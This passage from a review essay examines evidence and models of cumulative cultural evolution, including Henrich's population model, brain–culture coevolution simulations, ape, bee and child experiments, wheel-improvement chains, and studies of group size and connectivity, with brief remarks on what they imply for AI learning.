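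A shrinking population loses its hardest skills first. If N falls from 4,000 to 1,000, the yearly or generational change in every skill drops by 1.39β. A skill with an α of 8β goes from improving by 0.87β per generation to declining by 0.52β, while a skill with an α of 3.5β still improves, but more slowly. Henrich notes that people might keep reinventing a lost tool and losing it again, because too few learners would copy it well enough.

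He also considers learners who sometimes copy their parents instead of the best person. If they copy the best person a fraction p of the time, he finds that skill changes p times as fast, but the threshold stays the same. However, his equation gives no change when everyone copies a parent, which implies that copying a parent loses no skill on average. If copying a parent were as error-prone as copying an expert, a population that relied on parents would need many more learners.

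### How far to trust the numbers

Vaesen (2012), in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, tested how much depends on the lopsided Gumbel curve, which produces outstanding individuals fairly often. He replaced it with a symmetrical bell curve of the same variance and found that small populations still lose skills, but the best learner in a large population stands out less. If the average loss is the same as before, his formula raises the thresholds in the table from 19 learners to about 56, and from 616 to about 2.3 million. The existence of a threshold is therefore much better supported than any particular estimate of its size.

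The assumption that everyone copies the best person matters even more. It is conservative when explaining why a population lost skills, because people who choose worse teachers would lose them faster, but it makes gains too easy to explain. Powell and colleagues used Henrich's approach in a simulation to explain the first signs of modern human behaviour by rising population. When Vaesen reran the simulation with learners who chose their teachers at random or preferred typical ones, the effect of population disappeared. People often copy what most others do, and they may not be able to tell who the best net-maker is.

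The result also depends on how a model defines a skill's complexity. Henrich measures it by how inaccurately people copy the skill. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon defined complexity by how the parts of a system interact, so that changing one part may spoil another. In *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014) put Simon's definition into models of this kind and found that population size mattered much less. They add that the available evidence can't settle which definition is right.

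### A learner that loses nothing

Henrich wrote about human populations and does not ask what his equation implies for an agent that can copy perfectly, so the following extrapolation is not his. If α is zero, the threshold is exp(−0.577), or about 0.56, which means even a population of one is large enough. Henrich allows the N learners to be the same people from one season to the next, so N = 1 can stand for a single agent that repeats its own previous performance. With α at zero, that agent's skill grows by 0.577β each time, without limit.

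This is less impressive than it looks. When α is zero, the most common result equals the original, but the long tail raises the average above it, and 63% of attempts are improvements. An agent that neither gains nor loses on average has an α of 0.577β. Its threshold is one, so it stays at the same level when alone. Henrich's version of the model with a symmetrical curve gives the same result.

In Henrich's model, a second learner adds only a choice between two results. The equation would be the same if a single agent made all N attempts and kept the best result. An agent that never forgets its best design, can tell which of two designs is better, and has time for 616 attempts could do alone what takes 616 net-makers in the table. This supports the dependency view, because people in the model need one another for two reasons: they copy badly, and each of them gets only a few attempts in a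 lifetime.

However, the attempts have to differ. In *Cumulative culture spontaneously emerges in social navigators with imprecise memory*, Dalmaijer (2022) simulated very simple agents, modelled on homing pigeons, that travelled repeatedly between two points. The agents had a rough sense of the goal's direction, stayed close to any companion, and memorised landmarks on their first journey. Some made 60 journeys alone, and others made them in fixed pairs. In a third group, a newcomer replaced the more experienced member of each pair every 12 journeys.

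Only the third group kept improving from one set of 12 journeys to the next. At the settings that favoured improvement most, its efficiency (the straight-line distance divided by the distance travelled) rose by an average of 0.092 each time, compared with less than 0.001 for lone agents. The newcomers had no remembered route, so they strayed from the old one more often towards the goal than away from it, and they pulled their companions with them. A lone agent mostly retraced its first route.

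Dalmaijer's result suggests that a good memory can trap an agent in its own habits. It doesn't show that a lone agent must get stuck, because these agents never compared two routes or deliberately tried a new one. When Dalmaijer instead chose the settings that gave the best final route, lone agents reached an efficiency of 0.931 and the group with newcomers reached 0.945. A more capable agent might easily make up that difference by exploring, but this depends on whether it can think of attempts as varied as those of separate people.

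Henrich's equation also leaves out reasoning. Its learners improve on their teachers only by chance, and later learners copy the best results. If net-makers can work out why a knot slips, their most common result may be better than the net they copied. α is then negative, and skill grows at any population size. Henrich accepts that this can happen with simple skills, but he thinks it rarely happens with most human crafts, because within a few generations people make the improvements they can find through ordinary experience, and only those that are hard to figure out remain. But how hard an improvement is to figure out depends on who is trying, and his argument about people gives no reason to think that a much abler mind would run out of improvements at the same point.

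Finally, the equation describes one skill at a time. Real inventions often combine several, and a lone agent would have to learn them all, whereas a population can divide them among its members. But dividing them leaves fewer people practicing each skill. If only one adult in ten makes canoes, a population of 6,000 adults has 600 people to preserve the skill.

### Brains and culture in one simulation

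Henrich keeps people's mental abilities constant and lets the population vary. In *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018) also let brains evolve. They hypothesize that brains evolved to store and manage useful knowledge, whether an animal gets it by itself or from others. They assume that a bigger brain puts a greater burden on an animal but can hold more knowledge, and that knowledge helps the animal survive and reproduce.

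The simulation starts with 50 groups of 10 animals. Each animal has a tiny brain, no knowledge, and no tendency to learn from others. Brain size is a single number that also limits how much the animal can know. A bigger brain raises an animal's risk of dying before it reproduces, and gaining knowledge lowers that risk. For an animal with no knowledge, the risk is 25% at brain size 50 and 100% at brain size 100.

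A young animal in the simulation first learns either from its parent or by itself. It then gets a second chance to learn, either by experimenting or from other adults in the group. Genes, which can mutate, control the size of its brain, how often it learns socially, how often it looks beyond its parent, and how well it picks out knowledgeable adults. Groups with more knowledge can support more members, and a tenth of the animals move to another group in each generation. The simulation ran for 200,000 generations, treated as equivalent to the five or six million years since humans and chimpanzees separated.

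They repeated the simulation with different values of four parameters:

- Transmission fidelity (τ) is the share of a teacher's knowledge that a learner acquires on average. It ranged from 75% to 100%.
- The efficacy of individual learning (ζ) is the share of its own brain that an animal can fill by itself on average, from 10% to 90%.
- The richness of the environment (λ) is how much a given amount of knowledge reduces the risk of death.
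- Reproductive skew (φ) is how far the most knowledgeable animals have more offspring than the rest. At zero, all survivors are equally likely to reproduce.

In most runs the animals kept learning mainly by themselves. Some still evolved large brains, so culture is not the only way to evolve a large brain. A letter in Inference (2021) suggests that octopuses evolved theirs through learning alone in this way, since many are solitary, die soon after breeding, and have little chance to teach their young. The letter also notes that among African mole rats, which live in similar places, the solitary species have larger brains than the highly social ones.

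In other runs, a feedback loop began. Larger brains held more knowledge, which allowed larger groups. Larger groups had more knowledge to learn and more adults to learn it from, so selection favoured animals that were better at learning from others and spent longer doing so. These animals filled more of their brain capacity with knowledge, so the benefits of a still larger brain outweighed its drawbacks. Muthukrishna and colleagues count the resulting culture as cumulative if an animal with an average brain would have less than a 0.1% chance of acquiring the group's average knowledge by itself.

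This runaway growth occurred only under narrow conditions. Transmission had to be almost perfect when the simulation began with individual learners, though fidelity of about 85% was enough when all the animals began as social learners. The researchers acknowledge that their rules make it hard for social learning to get started, because an animal that learns socially but only from its parent wastes its second opportunity. The exact percentages may therefore be too strict.

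Individual learning had to be moderately effective for populations to build up a lot of knowledge through social learning. Animals that could easily fill their brains on their own had little reason to copy others. When individual learning was very poor, there was little knowledge to copy, and even the populations that did switch to social learning ended up with smaller brains and less knowledge. Reproductive skew, the degree to which more knowledgeable animals had more of the offspring, worked best at about 0.01, and both 0 and 0.05 were clearly worse. When the most knowledgeable animals had most of the offspring, brains grew quickly through individual learning, but the animals became too similar for social learning to develop, and many more of them died without reproducing. The environment also had to make knowledge useful enough to outweigh the disadvantages of the brain needed to hold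 it.

The requirement for good transmission from the start fits an older explanation of why so few species have cumulative culture. Boyd and Richerson (1996) observed that, with a few exceptions, social learning in other animals spreads behaviours that individuals could have learned alone. Young rats, for instance, come to like a food after smelling it on another rat's fur. Boyd and Richerson argued that cumulative culture requires learning by close observation, an ability that would have burdened the first good imitators and brought them little benefit, because nobody nearby knew anything complicated. In the simulation, this barrier can be measured, and it is lower when animals already learn socially for other reasons.

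### What the simulation implies about causes

If the simulation is roughly right, it makes little sense to divide the credit for human success between brains and culture, because each helped the other grow. Researchers can still test the effect of changing one parameter, and the takeoff fails if either individual learning or transmission is too poor. This is a more exact version of Yudkowsky's objection to dividing the credit like the return on a portfolio. Muthukrishna and colleagues write that "social learners stand on the shoulders of effective asocial learners," meaning that in this model culture begins with animals that can find things out for themselves.

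Individual learning may increase brain size at first, and culture may increase it further later, so the order of events is not simply "brains first" or "culture first". According to the letter in Inference, a switch to social learning can even make brains smaller for a while, because an individual with a small brain who learns from others can acquire as much knowledge as one with a larger brain who learns alone. Brain size on its own is therefore a poor guide to which kind of learning a species relied on.

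Much of this follows from what the researchers assumed, however. They didn't allow knowledge to exceed brain size, and they let knowledge offset the disadvantage of a bigger brain. The simulation also doesn't distinguish a bigger brain from a better-organised one, so it can't test Yudkowsky's suggestion that a small change in design made the difference. It does provide evidence that the assumed links between knowledge and brain size can produce runaway growth, but usually don't.

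*Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains* (Markov and Markov, 2020) provides some independent support, with a different simulation that also produced runaway growth under certain conditions. Runaway growth was more likely when some of the behaviours that animals learned from one another helped the individual and others helped the whole group.

The comparison with living species is encouraging but not decisive. Among simulated species that learned mostly from others, brain size and group size had a correlation of 0.72 (1 would be perfect), compared with 0.42 among those that learned mostly alone. In real primates the correlation is between 0.48 and 0.61, and many other groups of animals show no such simple relationship. Muthukrishna and colleagues didn't adjust the parameters to get this agreement. But the primate correlations were already known, and other theories,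 such as the idea that big brains evolved to cope with the politics of large groups, were designed to explain them.

The loop also can't explain why knowledge kept growing over the last 12,000 years, when brains did not grow. Muthukrishna and colleagues suggest that once brains reached a physical limit, partly because babies with larger heads are harder to deliver, knowledge grew in other ways. The simulation doesn't include the changes they describe, in which people divided knowledge among specialists, passed it on more accurately through schooling, and spent more of their lives learning.

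### Culture against genes

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, made a rough estimate in 2023 that once knowledge can accumulate, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as genes. He assumed that a brain adjusts itself in response to experience twice a second, which comes to about 1.2 billion adjustments over a generation of 20 years. Natural selection adjusts the genes once in that time. Pope argues that most animals' learning is lost entirely when they die. But if people pass on even one ten-thousandth of what they learn, about 120,000 adjustments per generation survive.

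The direction is hardly controversial. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, in *The cultural evolution of technology*, also hold that cultural evolution creates useful tools much faster than genetic evolution does. The size of the number is much less meaningful, because it depends on treating one adjustment in a brain as equal to one generation of natural selection, which can alter the frequency of many genes at once. Pope considers this conservative because he thinks brains learn better than natural selection does, but nobody has a common unit for comparing them. Much of what brains learn is also the same from person to person, or of no use to anyone else.

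A bigger problem is that the calculation works almost as well for chimpanzees, who also learn all their lives and pass on some of what they learn. By Pope's arithmetic, culture would match the genes if just one adjustment in 1.2 billion survived, so chimpanzee culture should have far outpaced chimpanzee genes. It hasn't, because knowledge that survives one generation can still be lost in the next, whereas Pope assumes that the surviving fraction is kept permanently. In Henrich's equation, knowledge declines when copying loses more than selection gains, however much people produce.

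Jan Kulveit, another AI researcher, raises a related objection. Long before humans existed, animals passed on what they had learned through means that included imitation and parental teaching. Monkeys have mirror neurons, brain cells that fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees another perform it. According to Kulveit, they make up about 10% of the neurons in two regions of the monkey brain, which suggests plenty of capacity for learning by watching. If passing on more knowledge would have brought such enormous benefits, evolution could have expanded these abilities. Pope's calculation estimates the size of the benefit but doesn't explain why only humans gained it, or why they gained it when they did.

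Kulveit prefers the explanation that ideas themselves began to spread and evolve. He illustrates it with a fantasy world where anyone who repeats a certain string of 128 bits can cast a spell that raises fitness by 50%. The ancestors of humans could have been more than able to pass the string on and still have gained nothing until someone discovered it. In real history, that discovery might have been fire, language or a new way of cooperating. He also warns against inferring the cause of the breakthrough from modern children, who absorb far more than young chimpanzees. Some ten thousand generations of living with culture have shaped them, so their talent for learning may be a result of the breakthrough. Similarly, the many differences between chihuahuas and wolves don't explain why people first tamed wolves.

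One reply to Kulveit is that the older channels were far too weak to matter. Monkeys seem to imitate very little despite their mirror neurons, and beavers do not learn to build better dams from the ones left by earlier beavers. If so, Pope can keep his main point by claiming only that earlier animals could not keep improving what they passed on. This reply is probably right, but it leaves open why such improvement began when it did. The narrow conditions in the Cultural Brain Hypothesis may explain the timing, since accurate transmission, clever ancestors and a rewarding environment might take a very long time to coincide in one lineage. The simulation can't confirm whether or when they did.

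Pope sees no reason to expect AI to make a jump like the human one, though he thinks it might take off in other ways, for example by doing AI research. He thinks the human jump happened because evolution left nearly all of the learning to brains, whose results were lost every generation, and that AI developers don't waste learning on anything like that scale. Kulveit answers that Pope can set the human case aside only if he knows what caused it, and that AI systems do waste a great deal of learning. A user could explain something new to GPT-4, the leading model at the time, and none of it would carry over to the next conversation.

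## Experiments with animals, children and groups of people

Hanson thinks chimpanzees fell behind humans because they are bad at passing on what they know. Yudkowsky thinks it has more to do with how well they reason. Psychologists can test both abilities in living apes and children. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Herrmann and colleagues gave the same 16 tasks to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Some tasks were about the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward, choosing the larger of two amounts, or reaching for something with a stick. Others were social, such as following a person's gaze, or watching someone get a reward out of a tube and then doing the same.

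The toddlers and the chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks, with 68% of trials correct, and the orangutans managed 59%. Chimpanzees were far better than toddlers with the stick (74% against 23%). On the social tasks, the toddlers got 74% right and the apes only 33% to 36%. This gap was widest in learning by watching, where most toddlers copied the demonstrator's solution and hardly any apes did.

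Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans start life with an advantage in social skills rather than general intelligence. In their account, these skills develop early and let children learn what the people around them know, and their later mastery of the physical world grows out of that learning.

But by two and a half, children have had toys, picture books and thousands of hours of talk, so their scores reflect culture as well as biology. Even their interest in other people could be partly a product of how they were raised. *Information-seeking in humans and great apes* (Moore, 2025) discusses the hypothesis that late mobility explains part of what looks like an inborn social ability. Human babies develop mentally long before they can move around, so they spend their first year watching their caregivers deal with the world, whereas a curious young chimpanzee can explore by itself. On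 this hypothesis, these habits of attention persist, and humans go on learning from others while apes go on learning more by themselves.

The comparison also put the children at a disadvantage, because their brains were still growing while the chimpanzees were ten years old on average. Adult humans would certainly beat adult chimpanzees on the physical tasks, but adult humans have had decades of culture. No human has both a mature brain and no culture, so no such comparison can isolate raw human ability. The testers were also human, which probably handicapped the apes in the social tasks.

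Equal scores on such a battery also don't imply equal minds. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that hand-raised ravens did about as well as great apes on a similar set of tasks, although a raven's brain is far smaller than an ape's. The tasks are short and simple enough for very different animals to pass, so they might not reveal a difference in, for example, the ability to carry out a long plan.

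### One puzzle box, three species

Herrmann's tasks tested one individual at a time, but culture accumulates in groups. Dean, Kendal and colleagues (2012), in *Identification of the social and cognitive processes underlying human cumulative culture*, gave the same puzzle box to groups of capuchin monkeys, chimpanzees and children aged three and four. Sliding a door released a modest reward. Pressing a button let the door slide further and release a better one, and turning a dial then released the best. The box was a small model of the ratchet, because each stage built on the one before.

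The chimpanzees had 30 hours with the box. Only one of the 33 reached the third stage, and its solution did not spread, although its companions could have learned from it. Four others reached the second stage. After 53 hours, two capuchins had reached the second stage and none had reached the third. The children had two and a half hours, and in five of their eight groups at least two children reached the third stage. The successful children tended to have received instruction from others, copied them and been given stickers that others had won. The chimpanzees and capuchins did almost none of this.

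Dean and colleagues had not tested children alone. *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning* reports that when researchers later did so, some children reached the final stage without help. So although the box meets Mesoudi and Thornton's four requirements, a single child could work out its solution. The remaining difference is in how readily solutions spread. It is also unclear why children teach so much. *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution* discusses the proposal that human culture accumulates because people teach, but this is hard to distinguish from the possibility that people teach because they have so much accumulated culture to pass on.

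### Learning what the group could not invent

In March 2024 two experiments, one with chimpanzees and one with bumblebees, challenged the view, long held by many researchers, that animals copy only what they could have discovered for themselves. The strongest version of this view is the "zone of latent solutions" hypothesis, according to which apes never copy the know-how for a behaviour. Under this hypothesis, seeing another ape at a termite mound may draw a young ape's attention to the mound and the sticks, but the young ape then reinvents the technique.

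In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024) studied 66 chimpanzees living in two groups at a sanctuary in Zambia. They put a box of peanuts in each enclosure. To get the peanuts, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer, hold it open against a spring, put the ball in a hole and let the drawer go back. About 75 balls lay around each box. The chimpanzees were keen enough to break the lid off in the first week, but in three months none of them used the drawer to get peanuts. The boxes stayed for another eight months with less supervision, and the keepers never found a ball inside.

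The researchers next trained one female from each group, out of sight of the others, in eight sessions of about 20 minutes. Over the following two months, 14 other chimpanzees learned the trick, all of which had watched it succeed at least nine times. The researchers estimated that a chimpanzee that had watched ten solutions learned at least 5.6 times as fast as one that had seen none.

Most of the chimpanzees never learned, however, and the share of successes due to social learning was estimated only as somewhere between 18.5% and 100%. Conditions also changed in the second phase, when the box was attached to the mesh of the indoor building and a person supplied the food. Van Leeuwen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet tell whether the chimpanzees copied the actual sequence of actions or used simpler cues about which objects mattered and where.

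In *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (2024), Bridges, Royka and colleagues put a drop of sugar solution under the lid of a box. To reach it, a bee had to push a blue tab out of the way, for no reward, before it could push a red tab to turn the lid. Three colonies without a demonstrator had access to closed boxes for 36 or 72 hours, and no bee opened one. One bee pushed the blue tab fully aside once but never followed it up. The researchers then paired 15 untrained bees with trained ones for up to 13.3 hours, and five learned to open the box.

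All five learners had partners that squeezed between the two tabs in one movement. None of the five bees whose partners pushed the tabs separately learned the skill. Only two of the learners later opened ten or more boxes alone, so the skill was near the limit of what a bumblebee can learn, but clearly beyond what these colonies found by themselves.

In both experiments, people invented the skill. The bumblebee demonstrators took about two days to train and refused to touch the blue tab until the researchers put a temporary reward under it. These animals could keep a skill they couldn't have invented. That fits Kulveit's point that an ability to copy may go unused for a very long time if nobody nearby has anything worth copying. It also weakens the idea that copying is the one thing other animals lack.

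The evidence is mixed even for chimpanzees. In *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make and use sharp stone tools*, four chimpanzees at the same Zambian sanctuary failed to learn stone toolmaking from six kinds of demonstration. Chimpanzees also tend to stick with a method they know, but improvements can accumulate only if individuals give up a method that works for one that works better. In the experiments that *Foundations of cumulative culture in apes* describes, chimpanzees practised a laborious way to get a token out of a box and then saw a high-ranking female use a quicker one. Only a small minority switched. When the experimenters made the old way much worse, most of those who watched a knowledgeable companion did switch, so they were able to change methods but usually didn't bother.

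Children are more willing to switch to a faster method, but they don't do so reliably. Davis, Rawlings and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive flexibility supports the development of cumulative cultural learning in children*, ran a similar test with 167 American children aged three to five. Most of those who had learned the slow method switched after seeing the fast one, but 85% of those who switched went back to the slow method at least once.

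Bees can learn what they can't invent, and homing pigeons can improve their routes from one set of partners to the next, which suggests that accumulation isn't what sets humans apart. Morgan and Feldman (2024) reach this conclusion in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*. They compare human culture with animal cultures and with forms of inheritance in which parents affect their offspring without changing their genes, and find cumulative change and accurate transmission in several of these. ASU News' *What makes human culture unique?* (2024) mentions humpback whale songs, which become more complex as they spread between groups, and chimpanzee tool use, which may be millions of years old.

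According to Morgan and Feldman, human culture differs from animal culture in being open-ended. Animal cultures develop for a while and then reach a limit, whereas there seems to be no fixed limit to what people can come to know or make. Morgan and Feldman suggest this is because people can hold in mind a long sequence of steps, with smaller goals nested inside larger ones, which animals may be unable to do. This hypothesis has not been tested with experiments like the puzzle boxes. If it is right, the human advantage would be both social and individual, because knowledge would accumulate through culture but would keep accumulating because of an ability of individual minds. That is much closer to Yudkowsky's position than the toddler experiment seemed to be.

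### Building a faster wheel

The cooks who add ash to maize show that a useful practice can survive without anyone understanding it, but not how the practice arose, since an earlier cook may have understood why it worked. In 2019 Maxime Derex and three colleagues tried to watch a technology improve in a controlled experiment and measure people's understanding of it along the way. ASU News' *Can technology improve even though people don't understand what they are doing?* (2019) describes the experiment in plain language.

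The technology was a wheel with four spokes that rolled down a one-metre rail. Each spoke carried a weight that could sit at any of 12 positions. Two things determine the wheel's speed. It spins more easily if the weights are close to the hub, and it gets a better start if its centre of mass is high and towards the slope. French students worked in 14 chains of five. Each student made five attempts, and everyone except the first in a chain saw their predecessor's last two settings and the resulting speeds. Afterwards, the students predicted which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster.

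The wheels improved a great deal, but the students' understanding did not. On their last attempt, the first students in the chains averaged 124 metres an hour, so the wheel took about 29 seconds to cover the metre. The fifth students averaged 146, or about 25 seconds. The best possible speed was 154, so the chains had closed more than 70% of the gap. For understanding, the first students scored 4.6 out of 10 and the fifth 4.5, both a little better than guessing.

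Perhaps students could see what their predecessor had done but not why, so the experimenters ran another 14 chains in which each student also wrote a short theory for the next. The wheels improved at about the same rate, and understanding still barely changed. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only six got one that covered both relevant factors. Fifteen got one about how close the weights were to the hub, 17 got one about the centre of mass, and 18 got something irrelevant. Those who inherited half of the explanation mostly tried wheels that fitted it, and they came to understand that half better and the other half worse. With only two factors to understand, the gain and the loss roughly cancelled out, but a bow or a boat involves many more factors that a partial theory could lead people to overlook.

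François Osiurak's team in Lyon thought the test of understanding was at fault. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, the team's account of its work, explains that students could answer "wheel 1", "wheel 2" or "no difference", and that "no difference" was always wrong. People tend to assume that every option on a test is sometimes right. A student who chose "no difference" for a third of the pairs could not score above 6.7, however well they understood the wheel. The team built a copy of the apparatus, wrote new 24-item tests without that option, and added a control group who never used the wheel.

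This time understanding rose along with speed. In *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture*, Osiurak, Lasserre and colleagues (2021) conclude that technical reasoning, the ability to think about how physical objects behave, is important for acquiring and improving technology and is what makes other people's work such a rich source of ideas. But their result shows only that understanding and performance can rise together. People might have understood the wheel better because they had handled better wheels.

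A third team, in Gothenburg, tried to resolve this with 90 people in 18 chains. Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, used the original ten pairs of wheels but removed the "no difference" option. Scores rose only slightly and were unrelated to the speed of the wheels people built, so that option can't fully explain the original result. Högberg and colleagues also graded the theories people wrote, which improved along with the wheels over the first four generations. They think the original test was flawed because people had practised building wheels but were tested on comparing them.

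This is a fair criticism, but the written theories are also a flawed measure of understanding. Each person had read the previous person's theory, so a good theory late in a chain may be partly inherited. Understanding would then also accumulate through culture. And although both theories and wheels improved along the chain, this doesn't show that one improvement caused the other.

All three experiments measured understanding and looked for a correlation. In *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution of technology*, Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex ran a better test by making understanding impossible for some participants. They recruited 900 people online for two experiments, with 30 chains of five in each condition. Some participants adjusted the weights on a simulated wheel and watched it roll. Others adjusted four abstract sliders, without knowing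 that the sliders stood for a wheel, and saw only how much money each setting earned. For the rest, the researchers shuffled the payments at random among the 20,736 possible settings. Each setting always earned the same amount, but gave no clue to what any other would earn, so these participants had no pattern to understand.

Earnings rose along the chains in every condition. The table shows the average rise per generation, in pence per attempt. The best possible setting earned 40 pence.

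| Condition | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Sliders with shuffled payments | 1.29 | 0.97 |
| Sliders that secretly followed the wheel | 1.61 | 1.01 |
| Visible wheel | 1.23 | 0.74 |

The rates were similar, but the levels differed. In the first experiment, people whose sliders followed the wheel earned about 11 pence more per attempt than people with shuffled payments. Much of this was luck, because beginners prefer symmetrical settings and a symmetrical wheel always rolls, so this group did well before learning anything. In the second experiment, the researchers removed this head start by making one weight twice as heavy and asking for the slowest wheel that would still reach the bottom. An advantage of about 4 pence remained, most of it from the first three generations.

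Saral and colleagues conclude that reasoning speeds up improvement early on by pointing people towards promising settings, and matters less as the remaining improvements get harder to predict. Watching the simulated wheel roll brought no overall benefit, although knowing that the task involved a wheel did affect where people started looking. The experiment is the cleanest evidence available for the process claim, because in the shuffled condition people could improve only by stumbling on a better setting and passing it on. It is also evidence that thinking helps, and helps more when a problem has more pattern, as problems in real technology usually do compared with the shuffled sliders.

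Neither Derex's first experiment nor this one included a person who made all 25 attempts alone. With shuffled payments, someone working alone with a notebook could have kept track of the best setting so far and done at least as well as a chain in which each newcomer saw only two earlier settings. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (Fay, De Kleine and colleagues, 2019) did include lone learners, in an experiment where 543 people made paper planes. Flight distance increased along chains in which each person saw one predecessor's work, and it increased about as much when one person kept trying alone. In tasks this small, a chain of people is a substitute for one person with more time, as the dependency view would predict.

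Understanding may also matter most when circumstances change, which none of the wheel experiments tested. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* points out that copying without understanding works as long as the situation stays the same. If the usual wood runs out, or an old tool has to do a new job, a person who knows why each step is there can change the right one. The wheel, the rail and the goal stayed the same throughout each experiment, which favoured blind copying.

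In *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena*, Derex (2022) distinguishes getting more out of an effect people already use from learning to use a new one. Making a bow shoot straighter is the first kind of progress, and discovering that bent wood stores energy is the second. He argues that the second kind makes human culture open-ended. The wheel tasks involve only the first, and Saral and colleagues say that creating new technologies may require reasoning that improving old ones does not. So there is good evidence that culture can get ahead of people's understanding when they refine technologies, but much less evidence that it can when they invent them.

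Copying may also take more thought than "blind copying" suggests. Osiurak, Claidière and colleagues argue in *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations* against the standard account, in which people mostly copy blindly and good variants survive. They propose that learners use technical reasoning to reconstruct what they see, and tend to change it in the same useful direction. A brain-imaging study from 2025 found that the brain network for technical reasoning becomes active when people watch others make tools or teach toolmaking. That fits Deutsch's suggestion that imitating a toolmaker requires working out what the toolmaker is doing. But brain activity can't show that learners need such reasoning, and the experiment with shuffled sliders is at least one case where they can benefit from copying without it.

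### More minds, and how to connect them

In Henrich's equation, skill depends on how many people try to copy the best performer. Derex, Beugin and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Experimental evidence for the influence of group size on cultural complexity*, with 366 men who played a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. The players first saw how to make a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net. At each attempt, they chose which tool to work on, and they could see how well others in their group had done and copy one of them. Larger groups lost less of what they had started with, improved on it more often, and were more likely to keep both tools in use.

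The result matches the equation well, but a group of 16 makes eight times as many attempts as a pair. The larger group may do better because it has more minds or just because it makes more attempts, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

In *Sociality influences cultural complexity* (2014), Muthukrishna, Shulman and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the number of learners the same and changing only how many predecessors each could learn from. In one experiment, people used an unfamiliar image-editing program to reproduce a picture, over ten generations of five people. Skill rose steadily across generations when people could learn from five predecessors, but did not improve when they could learn from only one. In a second experiment, the first generation were trained experts, and each generation had to tie a set of climbing knots. Skill declined in both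 conditions, but faster among people with a single teacher. By the last generation of each experiment, everyone with five teachers was better than everyone with one.

The second experiment shows, on a small scale, the loss of skill that Henrich's model describes. A weakness of both experiments is that everyone with five teachers belonged to one connected population, so an exceptional early participant could have raised the skill of everyone after them.

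Learning from more people doesn't always help. In the paper-plane experiment by Fay and colleagues, each person saw planes made by one, two or four predecessors. Those who saw more planes had better ones to choose from, as Henrich's model requires, but only the chains with a single predecessor improved. Fay and colleagues suspect that the extra planes overloaded people's memory and made it harder to copy the best one. The image-editing result may differ because of the task. Five sets of instructions for a program can each supply a different missing step, whereas mixing the folds of four good planes can produce a bad one.

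Cultural progress also has a limit that short experiments can't reveal. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* mentions a model by Mesoudi in which learning takes more effort as culture grows more complex, so people spend more and more of their lives catching up and have less time to add anything. On the whole, though, the paper supports the idea that larger and better-connected societies innovate more.

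Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, found that partially connected groups did better than groups in which everyone could see everything. As Pacific Standard's *Is There a Downside to Human Connection?* describes it, 144 students in Montpellier played in groups of six, mixing six ingredients on a computer to find a cure for a virus. The best cures required two intermediate discoveries, A and B, which came from separate lines of work. In some groups, all six students could see one another's results throughout. Other groups consisted of three pairs that exchanged members twice during the game.

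*The pitfalls of knowing more* (ASU News, 2016) reports that 58% of people in partly connected groups found the most complex cures, while no one in fully connected groups did. When everyone could see everything, the whole group followed the first good result, leaving no one to make the other discovery. In the partly connected groups, separate pairs were more likely to pursue different lines of work, and a student who changed pairs brought one discovery to people who had the other.

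The task suited partly connected groups because the best cures combined two lines of work. If a single line led to the best result, separating people would only slow them down. But many inventions combine things that developed apart. An earlier study by the same two researchers, *The foundations of the human cultural niche* (2015), also found faster accumulation in partly connected groups than in fully connected groups of the same total size. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* adds that, in models, an intermediate amount of connection can be best, because people with too many links converge on one solution and people with too few never combine what they have.

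This fits the idea of the collective brain, since the benefit still comes from having several minds, but it changes what the other minds contribute. In Henrich's equation they supply more attempts, and a single agent that made all the attempts itself would do as well. In the virus game they supply attempts that stay different because nobody sees all of them. It seems possible that one person could get the same benefit by deliberately pursuing two lines of work and refusing to drop the one that was behind. Derex and Boyd did not test this, although the students in the fully connected groups were free to try it and did not manage it.

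The 2015 study also measured how much reasoning contributes to such discoveries. People were much better than chance at choosing which combinations to try, and the researchers concluded that this ability is important for innovation. Groups still made more complex things than individuals working for the same amount of time. Players who saw exactly which resources had gone into an item could easily reproduce it, while those who saw only part of the recipe had to work out the rest.

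Having many minds is useful only if their best ideas survive. Thompson, van Opheusden and colleagues (2022) studied this in one of the largest experiments of its kind, reported in *Complex cognitive algorithms preserved by selective social learning in experimental populations*. Griffiths, who argued that human intelligence reflects human limits, is a coauthor. They asked 3,450 people to put a hidden sequence of numbers in order, which takes an algorithm, a definite procedure for deciding what to compare next. The task ran for 12 generations in 20 populations, and each participant could pass on a method to the next generation.

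A few participants discovered efficient sorting algorithms already known to computer scientists. These complex algorithms were rare and hard to explain to others. They tended to survive in populations where learners could choose whom to learn from. Without that choice, they often died out, and people settled on weaker methods that were easier to pass on. The choice of teacher mattered just as much in Vaesen's simulations.

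*Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution*, a 2024 review, concludes from work like this that culture can accumulate through selective copying of successful solutions alone, even when people don't know why a solution works. But laboratory participants usually see a score showing how well a solution works, which the maize cooks never had. The sorting algorithms also came from individual participants who worked them out, not from selective copying, and later participants usually lost them when they couldn't choose a teacher.

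## The archaeological and economic record

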